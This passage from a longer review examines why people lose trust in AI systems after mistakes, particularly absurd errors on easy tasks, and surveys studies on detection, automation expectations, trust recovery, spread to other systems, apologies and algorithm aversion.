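Users catch more of a system's mistakes on easy questions because they usually know the answers. A system that is wrong equally often on easy and hard questions will seem to fail mostly on the easy ones. Replies that miss the point are an exception, since users can spot them without knowing the right answer. Papenmeier and colleagues therefore predicted that mistakes on easy sentences would lower perceived accuracy the most.

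Their data also show that people can learn little about a system from questions they can't answer. On the impossible sentences, participants rejected 20% to 22% of the labels when all were right and 33% when most were wrong, so a classifier that got most of these sentences wrong looked only slightly worse than a perfect one. Participants who rejected a label weren't always sure of the decision, which one called "just my opinion and not definitely incorrect".

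Under this explanation, noticing an easy error lowers trust no more than noticing a hard one. But detection can't fully explain how people react once they notice an error. People whose search aid missed only easy targets became suspicious of it on difficult trials too. Detection explains why they noticed the misses, but to distrust the aid on difficult trials, they also had to assume that its performance on easy targets was a guide to its performance on hard ones. They may have had no better evidence, since they could check the aid only when they could see the target themselves. Detection and inference can therefore both contribute to the loss of trust.

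### Expecting machines to be nearly perfect

The perfect automation schema is a tendency to see automated systems as infallible. Researchers proposed it after finding that people said they favoured automated aids over human ones but were more likely to ignore the automated aids in practice. They reasoned that users expect people to make mistakes, while a single error by a machine contradicts what users believed about it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* still uses the schema to explain why people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is.

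Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) studied how people differ in this tendency in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which describes their questionnaire, the schema consists of high expectations of how well automation will perform and all-or-none beliefs, the view that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. People who scored high on one did not necessarily score high on the other, and only all-or-none beliefs significantly predicted how much trust people lost after errors.

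That result suggests that high expectations alone don't make trust fragile. Someone who expects a system to be right 99% of the time may not be bothered by one mistake, because they already expect a few. But someone who thinks that machines either work or are broken will conclude from a single mistake that this one is broken.

The schema alone predicts that people will judge machines more harshly than humans, but not that they will mind failures on easy tasks more than failures on hard ones, because both show that the machine isn't perfect. It would explain the extra loss of trust after an absurd mistake only if people expected perfection mainly on easy tasks.

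There is some evidence that users expect AI to do especially well on easy tasks. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, 43% of participants' estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of estimates for a randomly chosen person. But only 3% of participants gave ChatGPT 100% on every problem, and estimates fell as the problems got harder, so an easy failure was much more surprising than a hard one.

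Surprise and inference about ability are hard to tell apart, since the most surprising failures often seem the most informative. But if strong and weak systems both make a certain slip about 1% of the time, seeing it should surprise people without changing their opinion of the system's ability much.

The schema also has two weaknesses as an explanation of why easy failures matter more. First, people don't always hold machines to a higher standard. They may trust a human expert more than a machine from the start and be no more forgiving when the expert makes a mistake. Second, if expecting perfection of machines caused the difference between easy and hard failures, that difference should have been smaller for a person than for ChatGPT in the maths experiment, but it wasn't.

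### Ease of recall

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. A user may notice ten mistakes over a month but remember only the silly ones. High expectations could add to this. According to *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, people who expect near-perfect performance pay too much attention to a machine's errors.

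In an invented example, two museum curators use an AI system to caption 500 old photographs, and each corrects ten mistakes. The first curator's mistakes are all dates that are off by a few years. The second curator's are absurd, such as describing a cow as a sofa or a bishop as a lamp. Three months later, the first curator remembers two of the mistakes and the second remembers nine. The second also gives a much lower estimate of the system's accuracy, even though both noticed every mistake at the time.

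If failures on easy tasks weigh more because they are easier to recall, the difference should grow over time and shrink if users can look at a record of the system's errors. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest ease of recall as a possible reason for their result, but they asked for estimates straight after the task, so their experiment would have missed a bias that takes weeks to develop.

Recall is unlikely to explain the result of the maths experiment. Participants saw a single failure and then gave their new estimate, so there was nothing to forget.

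### Lost predictability

Anthis and colleagues had a different reason for predicting that easy failures would reduce use. They thought people would find a tool harder to predict if it failed at simple diagrams but succeeded at complex ones, and that risk-averse people would then bid less for it.

After finding no significant difference in bids, the researchers proposed that alignment and clarity both matter. Alignment is how well the system's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the system can and can't do. Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve, because a user whose expectations are right needs to see fewer examples. But a user can also reach clarity without alignment, through long experience or because the pattern is very easy to see.

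An AI system that is excellent at translation but always misreads clocks would surprise most new users, so its alignment would be low. After a week they would know not to ask it to read a clock, so its clarity would be high. A tool doesn't have to resemble a person to be predictable. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but nobody finds this confusing.

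Knowing where a system fails lets people use it selectively. Suppose an AI tool gets 80 out of 100 tasks right. Doing a task by hand takes ten minutes, and checking the tool's answer takes two. If the user can recognise in advance the 20 tasks the tool will fail, they can do those by hand and accept the other 80 answers unchecked, which takes 200 minutes. If the failures could be anywhere, the user has to check all 100 answers and redo 20 of them, which takes 400 minutes. The tool is equally accurate in both cases, but it saves less time when the user can't predict its failures.

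Each bid in Anthis and colleagues' experiment was for a single attempt, so the bids were not well suited to measuring this benefit. Someone who is sure the chance of success is 50% should bid the same on a single attempt as someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, even if both dislike risk. The second person would bid less only if they also disliked not knowing the odds. A better measure would let users choose which tasks to hand over.

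Anthis and colleagues think the two groups' bids were similar because the pattern of errors was about equally clear to both. This explanation is reasonable, but they developed it after seeing the results. They expect hard-to-detect patterns, such as failures that depend on unusual characters in the labels, to reduce reliance more than failures on easy tasks do.

### Which explanations fit the evidence?

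The explanations make different predictions about when the extra loss of trust should disappear.

| Explanation | The extra loss after easy failures should disappear when... |
|---|---|
| Inference about ability | users stop judging the AI's difficulty by human difficulty |
| Detection | users learn which answers are wrong |
| Expecting perfection | users expect some mistakes on easy tasks |
| Ease of recall | users judge at once or can see a record of the errors |
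| Lost predictability | users know where the system fails |

The maths experiment favours inference about ability, because failures on easy tasks still weighed more when participants knew which answer was wrong. Success on a hard task also raised confidence more than success on an easy one, as the ability model predicts. Detection and the perfect automation schema are about errors, so they don't explain this difference.

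With the failure rates in the example of the 2,000 systems, the model predicts that difficulty should affect beliefs more after a failure than after a success, but participants showed the opposite. This doesn't refute the model, because it allows other failure rates that would reverse this prediction. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may see less difference between easy and hard failures than between easy and hard successes, but this restates the result more than it explains it.

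Surprise could also explain much of the maths experiment, since a success on a hard problem is unexpected too. Dreyfuss and Raux's other evidence is inconclusive. Detection is an unlikely explanation for the Dewey result, but the stranger replies may have suggested low ability, surprised parents more, or made the chatbot seem less predictable. People delegated tasks more sensibly when the researchers made an AI seem less human, which is somewhat better evidence for projection.

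Detection has the best support in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, where participants had to find the mistakes themselves.

The diagram experiment is harder to interpret. Participants saw a summary of the errors, so detection and recall both predict the small difference in bids that Anthis and colleagues found. Lost predictability also predicts a small difference if the pattern of errors was clear. Inference about ability predicts a larger difference, but only if people saw the complex diagrams as much harder than the simple ones. There is weak evidence that people who rarely follow news about AI reacted more strongly, which would fit projection, since they probably know least about which tasks are hard for AI.

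### An experiment to separate inference from detection

A direct test would vary the difficulty of the failed task and whether participants learn that the answer is wrong. Each participant would see an AI system's answers to the same ten questions, five easy and five hard, and say whether they thought each answer was right. The system would make one mistake, on an easy question for half the participants and on a hard question for the other half. Within each half, some participants would then see every answer marked right or wrong, and the others would get no feedback. Finally, everyone would estimate the system's chance of correctly answering new easy and hard questions, with a bonus for accurate estimates.

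Suppose that a hard failure lowers the estimate by 10 points if the participant knows about it. If only detection matters, an easy failure also costs 10 points, but without feedback 80% of participants notice the easy failure and 30% notice the hard one. If only inference matters, everyone notices both, and an easy failure costs 15 points. The extra loss after an easy failure would then be:

| What drives the difference | Without feedback | With feedback |
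|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 5 points | 0 points |
| Inference only | 5 points | 5 points |
| Both | 9 points | 5 points |

The first two explanations lead to different results only when there is feedback, so experiments without feedback can't separate them. If both matter, feedback should reduce the extra weight of a failure on an easy task without removing it.

The experiment would need about 2,200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the difference from 5 points to zero, if estimates varied as much as they did in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment.

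Easy and hard questions also differ in length, subject and other ways that could affect trust. Researchers could instead show everyone the same clearly marked mistake on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle and change only what they say about its difficulty. To avoid lying, they could choose a puzzle that most engineers solve and most other people don't, then tell each participant only one group's success rate. Everyone would know about the mistake, so differences in trust couldn't come from some participants missing it. If those who thought the puzzle was easy lost more trust, they would have to be reacting to its apparent difficulty.

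Another group could see an easy mistake and learn that the best and worst performers make it about equally often. They should lose little trust if they are judging ability, but as much as after any other easy mistake if they are reacting to a broken expectation of perfection.

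## How long does the loss last, and how far does it spread?

In most experiments, people regain trust slowly or only partly after an AI makes errors. Some of the loss also spreads to other tasks and other AI systems. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary errors, and none of the studies below compared how long distrust lasts after absurd mistakes and after plausible ones.

### Do failures count for more than successes?

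The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He was writing about public trust in the people who manage hazards such as nuclear power plants, and he gave four reasons. People notice an accident far more than a day without one. Bad news affects their trust more than good news does, and they find sources of bad news more credible. Distrust also perpetuates itself, because people avoid what they distrust and so miss experiences that might change their minds.

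Research on automation mostly finds that trust falls faster after failures than it rises while the automation is working well. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues cite several such studies in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*.

However, this pattern doesn't prove that people overreact to failures. A simple model of learning called the delta rule shows why:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

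The outcome is 100% for a success and 0% for a failure, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose a user thinks a system is right 90% of the time and has a learning rate of 0.1. A success raises the estimate to 91%, and a failure lowers it to 81%. The user applies the same rule to both outcomes, but the failure moves the estimate nine times as far because it is much further from what the user expected. If the system really is right 90% of the time, there are nine successes for each failure, so the estimate stays near 90%. If the user starts at 50% instead, a success and a failure each move the estimate by 5 points.

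In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) tested the delta rule and several rival models on data from 240 students who had classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right. Their estimates lagged behind changes in the adviser's reliability and depended heavily on its latest results.

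The best-fitting model was a version of the delta rule with two learning rates. In it, people normally rely on an estimate that changes slowly, but switch to one that changes quickly when a result surprises them enough. An absurd mistake by a system with a good reputation might cause such a switch, but the ship experiments didn't test this because they used ordinary errors. The students also differed a great deal in how they learned.

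People who see both a system's failures and its successes can even trust it more than people who see neither. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Those who were told the real outcome after each prediction followed the AI more than those who weren't, probably because the AI was better at the task than they were.

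Participants still trusted the AI significantly less on later couples after a single case in which they had followed it and then found that their own first guess was better. They also often moved their later predictions away from its advice. The AI's errors were very plausible, since hardly anyone can reliably predict who will want a second date.

### A betting game with confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a 60-question game to study how trust recovers. For each question, players saw a simulated AI's answer and the AI's confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had won.

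The AI was normally right 70% of the time and tended to show more confidence when it was right (45% to 85%) than when it was wrong (20% to 55%). A control group of 39 people saw this normal behavior on all 60 questions. Another 30 people saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers in a row with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal questions.

The players who saw the five confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They also judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the control group. Dhuliawala and colleagues found a drop of 1.4 cents when they compared players with their own earlier betting.

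A third group saw five right answers with very low confidence instead. Their bets fell less, but their later winnings fell almost as much. They earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents after the confident errors and 5.2 cents in the control group.

Other groups saw between one and nine confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 on |
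|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% | 118 cents |

One error had no significant effect on bets. After five errors, bets fell and stayed down for the rest of the game, even though players again became nearly as good as the control group at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones. More than five errors didn't lower bets any further, but with about 30 people in each group, it is hard to say where the loss levels off.

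The bets are an unusual measure of trust because players bet on their own judgement. Someone who was sure that the AI was wrong could bet 10 cents on that, so a low bet shows doubt about whether the AI's confidence was a useful guide, not a belief that the AI is usually wrong. Some of that doubt was reasonable. A system that is right 70% of the time gives five wrong answers in a row only about once in 400 attempts, so a run like that suggested that something had changed.

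The game was also short, averaging 6.7 minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the damage as long-term, but they measured it over 45 questions in a single sitting. They note that people who use a system occasionally, as they might a search engine, may have weaker feelings about it by the next time they use it.

None of the errors were absurd. The researchers used invented questions with key information missing, so players couldn't know or look up the answers and learned of each error only because the game told them. An AI can evidently lose trust for a whole session just by being confidently wrong several times in a row.

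### Trust that returned and trust that kept falling

In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) studied mistakes much closer to absurd ones. One robot wiped shaving cream off people's legs, and another fed them with a spoon. The bathing robot sometimes stopped early, smeared the cream on the mattress or pressed down on the person's leg. The feeding robot sometimes brought an empty spoon, dropped food on the person or flung food at them. Wald and colleagues didn't measure how hard people find these tasks, but most adults can wipe a leg or fill a spoon.

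Each robot performed its task nine times, in three sets of three. The first set had no errors, and the other two sets included three deliberate errors in total. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each set. Ten younger adults, with an average age of 26, tried both robots.

Participants' ratings of the bathing robot's reliability, competence and understandability fell after the second set, then rose almost to their original level after the third, even though the robot was still making mistakes. Their ratings of the feeding robot fell and stayed down. Wald and colleagues suggest that the bathing errors may have seemed less severe. People may also have started to expect mistakes and found they could tolerate them.

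The first and third sets didn't differ significantly, but with ten people, that is weak evidence that trust recovered completely. The ratings also didn't match what people said they would buy. Only three of nine younger adults said they might buy the bathing robot for an older relative, while 16 of the study's 19 participants would consider the feeding robot. Some thought bathing was too sensitive or dangerous a task for a robot, however well it performed.

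The other nine participants, older adults with an average age of 82, tried only the feeding robot. Their ratings didn't change significantly after the errors, but only four of the nine reported seeing an error, compared with eight of nine younger adults. As with the sentences about jackets and laptops, they may have kept their trust because they didn't notice the mistakes, rather than because older people are more forgiving. Wald and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two age groups' changes in trust.

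Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust fell while the system improved, the opposite of the bathing result. Participants saw an image of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and had to say which colour covered more of it. The split was 51 to 49, so the task was hard and the automated aid's errors were plausible. For 53 people, the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% over 300 images, but their trust fell throughout. In *Most people don't trust automation*, Dalhousie University's account of the research for general readers, the team reports that users never regained any trust.

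Participants received no feedback, though, and often couldn't have known whether the aid was right because the images were so hard, so many may have missed the improvement. Their accuracy rose along with the aid's, which suggests that they were still taking its advice at least sometimes, while rating it less and less trustworthy.

In a second experiment, the aid started at 70% reliability, and trust rose as it improved. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that automation should be about 70% reliable before people start using it. That is sensible advice, but the experiments don't show that the bad start in the first experiment ruined trust. During the first 50 images, people trusted the 70% aid less than people in the first experiment had trusted an aid that was no better than chance.

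Rittenberg and colleagues describe a more encouraging 1992 study by Lee and Moray, in which trust in a system that was 75% to 80% efficient fell when faults occurred but recovered soon afterwards. Trust seems to recover only if the system is good enough to be worth using and users can see that it is working.

The players in the betting game had to keep watching the AI for all 60 questions, but outside the laboratory users can stop using a system, and then they see no more of its successes. Suppose the bookkeeper who sorts 85% of invoices correctly on her own believes that her AI system gets 90% right. With a learning rate of 0.1, one restaurant bill filed under livestock lowers her estimate to 81%, so she goes back to sorting invoices herself. Three correct invoices in a row would bring the estimate back above 85%, but she never sees them. Her loss of trust could last for years, even though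 she would have recovered in an afternoon if she had kept watching. This is an example of Slovic's fourth reason, and short experiments in which everyone must continue can't measure it.

### Spread to other tasks

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested whether distrust spreads from one kind of question to another. They labelled questions as trivia or maths and had the AI make confident errors on only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. More than half of the loss therefore spread, but players still distinguished between the two kinds.

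Both kinds of question appeared in the same game and looked much alike. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used tasks with less in common. With a simulated AI assistant, 240 participants did ten problems each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, in random order. They saw the correct answer after each problem. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. The researchers fixed how many errors the assistant made but not how absurd they were, so these count as ordinary errors.

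Participants carried their opinion of the assistant from one task to the next. A person who ended a task rating the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher than another person did typically started the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this difference could come from people who always give high numbers. But the assistant's real accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate in an analysis that left out participants' earlier ratings. Because the task order was random, this is good evidence that experience with one task affected expectations of another.

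The effect fades quickly as people change tasks. If a run of grammar mistakes lowers someone's estimate of the assistant by 20 points, their estimate is 6 to 8 points lower when they start travel planning. If the same share carries over to the next task, and nothing else happens in between, about 2 or 3 points of the loss remain. Behaviour changes less than belief. By Biswas and colleagues' estimates, a belief that is 8 points lower would reduce the number of problems someone hands to the assistant from 30 in 100 to about 27.

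Biswas and colleagues consider it irrational to carry over any belief between unrelated tasks. That seems too strict for real AI systems. A newer model is often better than an older one at grammar, planning and pictures, so performance on one task is some evidence about the others. Carrying beliefs over was a mistake in this experiment, however, because the researchers had set the three accuracy levels separately.

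Within each task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose someone thinks the assistant is right 60% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen ten answers. By Bayes' rule, one wrong answer should lower the estimate by 5.5 points, to 54.5%. A typical participant would lower it by about 3 points.

The researchers estimated how firmly participants held their beliefs by asking them beforehand how one right or wrong answer would change their minds. The result therefore partly reflects the difference between how people expected to react and how they did. It also combines successes and failures, so it doesn't show which had more influence. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people usually panic after an ordinary error. Slow updating makes the first loss of trust smaller, but it means users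 need more correct answers to regain that trust.

How far a loss of trust spreads probably depends on which tasks users see as related. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing a model's answer to another. These changes were regular enough for a language model to predict.

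The researchers then tested AI models on the questions that people would choose to give them after making such inferences. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones, because people were more willing to use them on questions the models couldn't answer. The models' mistakes were ordinary benchmark errors, and GPT-4 is now very old, but the same kind of inference could lead people to trust a model too little after an absurd mistake. A person who sees a model miscount coffee mugs may stop asking it to count other things, including spreadsheet entries, which it might count well.

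### Spread to other AI systems

People also hold one AI's failures against other AIs. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies (3,724 participants) on failures in government services, such as wrongly allocated disability benefits. Participants who learned that one algorithm had failed expected a different algorithm to fail too. They generalized less from one person's failure to another person.

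Longoni and colleagues explain this by saying that people see AI systems as an out-group, a group they don't belong to, and tend to think members of an out-group are all alike. In a survey, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various human and algorithmic officials. The average rating was 5.3 out of 7 for the humans and 1.9 for the algorithms.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*) also found, in four experiments in other settings, that an AI's error lowered opinions of other AI systems more than a comparable human error lowered opinions of other people. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. If they are right, showing that a system has improved should limit the spread, whereas if Longoni and colleagues are right, showing how the systems differ should help more. Both explanations could be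 partly true.

The damage doesn't always spread further for AI than for humans. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied AI and human assistants that behaved immorally. In their first experiment, the AI's behaviour damaged opinions of all chatbots about as much as the human's damaged opinions of all human assistants. In the second, where the assistant had a name, the damage still spread from one AI to others but not from one human to others. A name may remind people that humans are individuals without doing the same for AI.

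These studies involved harmful, immoral or ordinary failures, and none varied how absurd the failure was. They also mostly compared AI with humans, so an effect that was larger for AI could still be small. Biswas and colleagues describe some evidence that willingness to use AI changes too. In a study by Richardson and colleagues, people who had worked with one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones.

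Whether this kind of spread is a mistake depends on how similar the systems are. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies buy their algorithms from different companies or build their own, so one agency's failure is poor evidence about another's. Chatbots have more in common. In Wunderlich's test, 33 of the 53 models got the car wash question wrong every time, so someone who saw one of them fail would have been right to doubt that the others could answer it. But they would have had much less reason to doubt that the other models could translate a letter.

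### Apologies

Chatbots often apologise when a user points out a mistake. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three kinds of apology: a rote one, an empathic one that acknowledged the user's feelings, and one that explained the error. The 162 participants saw a chatbot give a biased answer, make a factual error, or hallucinate (invent something with no basis). They were then shown apologies in pairs and chose one from each pair.

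Participants generally preferred the apology with an explanation, but they preferred the empathic one after a biased answer and had no clear preference after a hallucination. These preferences don't show whether any apology restores trust, because participants never compared an apology with no apology. Whether an explanation changes how people use a system afterwards is a separate question.

Participants were more willing to use the chatbot again after a factual error than after a biased answer or a hallucination. In about 18% of the coded reactions to factual errors, participants called the mistake minor, and in another 12% they blamed a person, for example for giving unclear input. However, a combined score for negative feelings and unwillingness to use the chatbot again didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of error. None of these categories is the same as absurdity, since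 a hallucinated court case can look plausible and a factual error can be as absurd as giving a horse six legs.

An apology from a person is partly a promise to do better, and there is some evidence that people want the same from a machine. In research by Berger and colleagues, cited by Longoni and colleagues, people who received bad advice lost more confidence in an algorithm than in a human adviser, unless the algorithm could learn. Together with Dai and colleagues' finding, this suggests that visible improvement would do more for trust than a well-worded apology.

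A chatbot's apology is usually poor evidence that it has improved. The correction may help for the rest of the conversation, but unless the system stores it or the company changes the model, the chatbot will have the same weakness in the next one. If it apologises for telling someone to walk to the car wash, then the next day tells them to walk to the petrol station to fill up the car, they have reason to distrust its apologies too.

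## Is the revised trust closer to what the system deserves?

After seeing an AI make mistakes, people often judge its accuracy more realistically but make worse decisions about when to use it. An absurd mistake is usually good evidence of how the AI will perform on similar tasks and weaker evidence of how it will perform on others, so the best response is often to stop using it for similar tasks and keep using it for the rest. In one experiment where people had that option, between a quarter and a half of them missed it.

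### What a good revision looks like

Suppose an AI system gets 90% of hard cases and 85% of easy ones right, while a person gets 70% of the hard cases and 99% of the easy ones right. If half the cases are easy, the person is right 84.5% of the time and the AI 87.5%. If the person handles the easy cases and the AI handles the hard ones, they get 94.5% right.

Now the person sees the AI fail at an easy case. If they give up on the AI, they end up 10 points below the best arrangement. If they shrug off the failure because the AI is better on average, and hand it everything, they end up 7 points below. The cost of each mistake depends on the mix of work:

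| Share of cases that are easy | Person alone | AI alone | Person does easy cases, AI does hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 94.5% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 85.5% | 98.1% |

Someone whose work is nearly all easy loses only 2 points by abandoning the AI, so what looks like an overreaction may do them little harm.

Splitting the work with the AI also requires telling easy cases from hard ones. If half the cases are easy and half are hard, a person who sorts 80% of them correctly still gets 91.1% of the answers right. A person who sorts fewer than about 59% correctly would do better to give the AI every case.

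Trust should also change by the right amount. Suppose a person believes that the AI gets 99.5% of easy cases right, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen 100 answers. By Bayes' rule, one failure should lower their estimate to 98.5%. This small drop puts the AI below the person's own 99%, so they should take over the easy cases. A big change in reliance after one mistake therefore doesn't prove that the person overreacted. Their estimate for hard cases should fall only to the extent that failure on easy cases predicts failure on hard ones.

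### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people overreact comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The title is their name for avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. In the first of five studies, 361 people and a statistical model each predicted how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates, using information from the students' applications. Some participants first saw the model's results for 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would decide a bonus of up to $10.

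*An example data analysis*, which reworks the original data, gives the number who chose the model:

| What participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own results | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| The model's results | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's predictions and $1.38 by using their own, so most of those who had watched the model made the worse choice. In another task, people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it.

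Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform the human forecaster. In the four studies that allowed a comparison, even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one study the difference was not significant. Seeing the human forecaster's errors did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human.

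These were ordinary forecasting errors. Participants rated the model as better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes, so an absurd error would have contradicted that belief.

Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to estimate the model's performance too, which makes it possible to check whether the revised beliefs were more accurate.

| Estimate of the model's performance | Saw no results | Saw the model's | Saw both | Truth |
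|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions within 5 percentiles (students) | 47% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
| Perfect predictions out of 50 (states) | 30.4 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Average error in ranks (states) | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

People who had seen the model were much closer to the truth on the first two measures but further from it on the third, because they overestimated the model's typical error.

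More realistic beliefs led to worse bets partly because participants also overrated themselves. In the first study, people who had seen no results expected 37% of their own predictions to fall within 5 percentiles, and people who had seen only the model's results expected 33%, but the actual figure was 14%. Seeing the model's results lowered people's estimates of its accuracy by 18 points and of their own by only 4, so the model now looked like the worse option.

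That can't be the whole explanation. People who had seen both sets of results still expected the model to come within 5 percentiles of the correct answer more often than they would (37% against 32% of the time), yet 77% bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

### Replies and replications

According to *Replication report resources*, a set of teaching notes, Jung and Seiter (2021) repeated the larger airline study and found an effect similar to the original 14 percentage points. Dietvorst and colleagues had run the original study, with 1,036 participants, partly because some of their earlier, similar studies had given weaker results.

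*Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023) did not find the same aversion. Young adults in the study could tie their earnings to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns and had no strong preference about who produced them. After an error, they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the human manager. But they moved to the algorithm more slowly than they should have, because they had trouble separating skill from luck.

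*Algorithm appreciation* reports six experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, or when they had expertise in forecasting. This is consistent with Dietvorst and colleagues' findings, since 65% of their participants chose the model before seeing any results.

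*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, is the reply that bears most directly on absurd mistakes. It defines a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. In two of the four experiments, one with a predictive model and one with a large language model, blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. Participants avoided people who made blatant mistakes much as they avoided algorithms that did. A third experiment suggests that blatant mistakes account for some of the aversion in a direct replication of an influential earlier study. These results come from a conference abstract without effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much blatancy matters.

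Much of this dispute is about whether people are harsher on machines than on other people. Someone who is equally harsh on both could still misjudge how much trust they deserve.

In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, an absurd mistake moved trust further from what the system deserved. On average, participants already underestimated how well ChatGPT would do on hard problems, and seeing it fail at an easy one lowered their estimates further.

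### When a large loss is reasonable

An absurd error can also reveal a weakness the user had no reason to expect, and the user can't tell how many others there are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats this as a problem of missing information. Users care how reliable a system is on the question in front of them, but they usually see only rough signals of its overall quality.

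In the simplest version of his model, questions lie along a line and the true answer varies irregularly from one point to the next. The AI has learned the true answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in the gaps between them as well as it can. Its answers are least reliable in the middle of a wide gap. The average squared error within a gap is proportional to the gap's width.

A bad answer suggests that the question fell in a wide gap between the points the system learned. If the user already knows how densely those points lie, the bad answer is a reason to distrust only the answers to nearby questions. If the user doesn't know, it is also evidence that the points are sparse everywhere, so some general loss of trust makes sense.

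This second effect can be large. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI fails at only 1% of the kinds of task that people find easy, and a 10% chance that it fails at 20% of them. On average, they expect it to fail at 2.9%. They try one kind of easy task and it fails. By Bayes' rule, they should now expect it to fail at 14%, nearly five times as many. If they then try ten other kinds and the AI manages them all, they should expect it to fail at about 5%, so it would be reasonable to lose a lot of trust after the failure and regain most of it after the successes.

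The calculation assumes that the user chose the task without knowing that the AI would fail. A screenshot that thousands of people have shared doesn't fit this assumption, because someone picked it for the absurd mistake it shows. Users can learn from it that the weakness exists, but almost nothing about how common such weaknesses are.

People may also tend to react too little, as Biswas and colleagues' participants did after ordinary results. If that is typical, a stronger reaction to an absurd mistake could sometimes be closer to the right size, though it could still change their trust in the system on the wrong tasks.

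### All-or-nothing choices and humanlike presentation

Dreyfuss and Raux also worked out the long-run behavior of a user who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI, and so assumes that whoever has more ability is better at every task. If the AI beats people on hard tasks, the user concludes that it must beat them on easy ones too, and hands over everything. If it does badly enough on easy tasks, the user may conclude that it is worse at everything and stop using it. Dividing the tasks between the user and the AI is never stable, even when it is the most profitable arrangement. Not using the AI is always stable, because the user sees no results that could change their mind.

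They tested part of this theory with 60 maths problems, half blue and half green. People solve 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants gave each problem to a person or the AI and saw whether their pick had solved it. At the end, they chose who would do ten more problems of each colour, for a larger reward. On average, people would solve 10.1 of those 20 problems and the AI would solve 13.2. Giving the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI would raise the average to 14.4.

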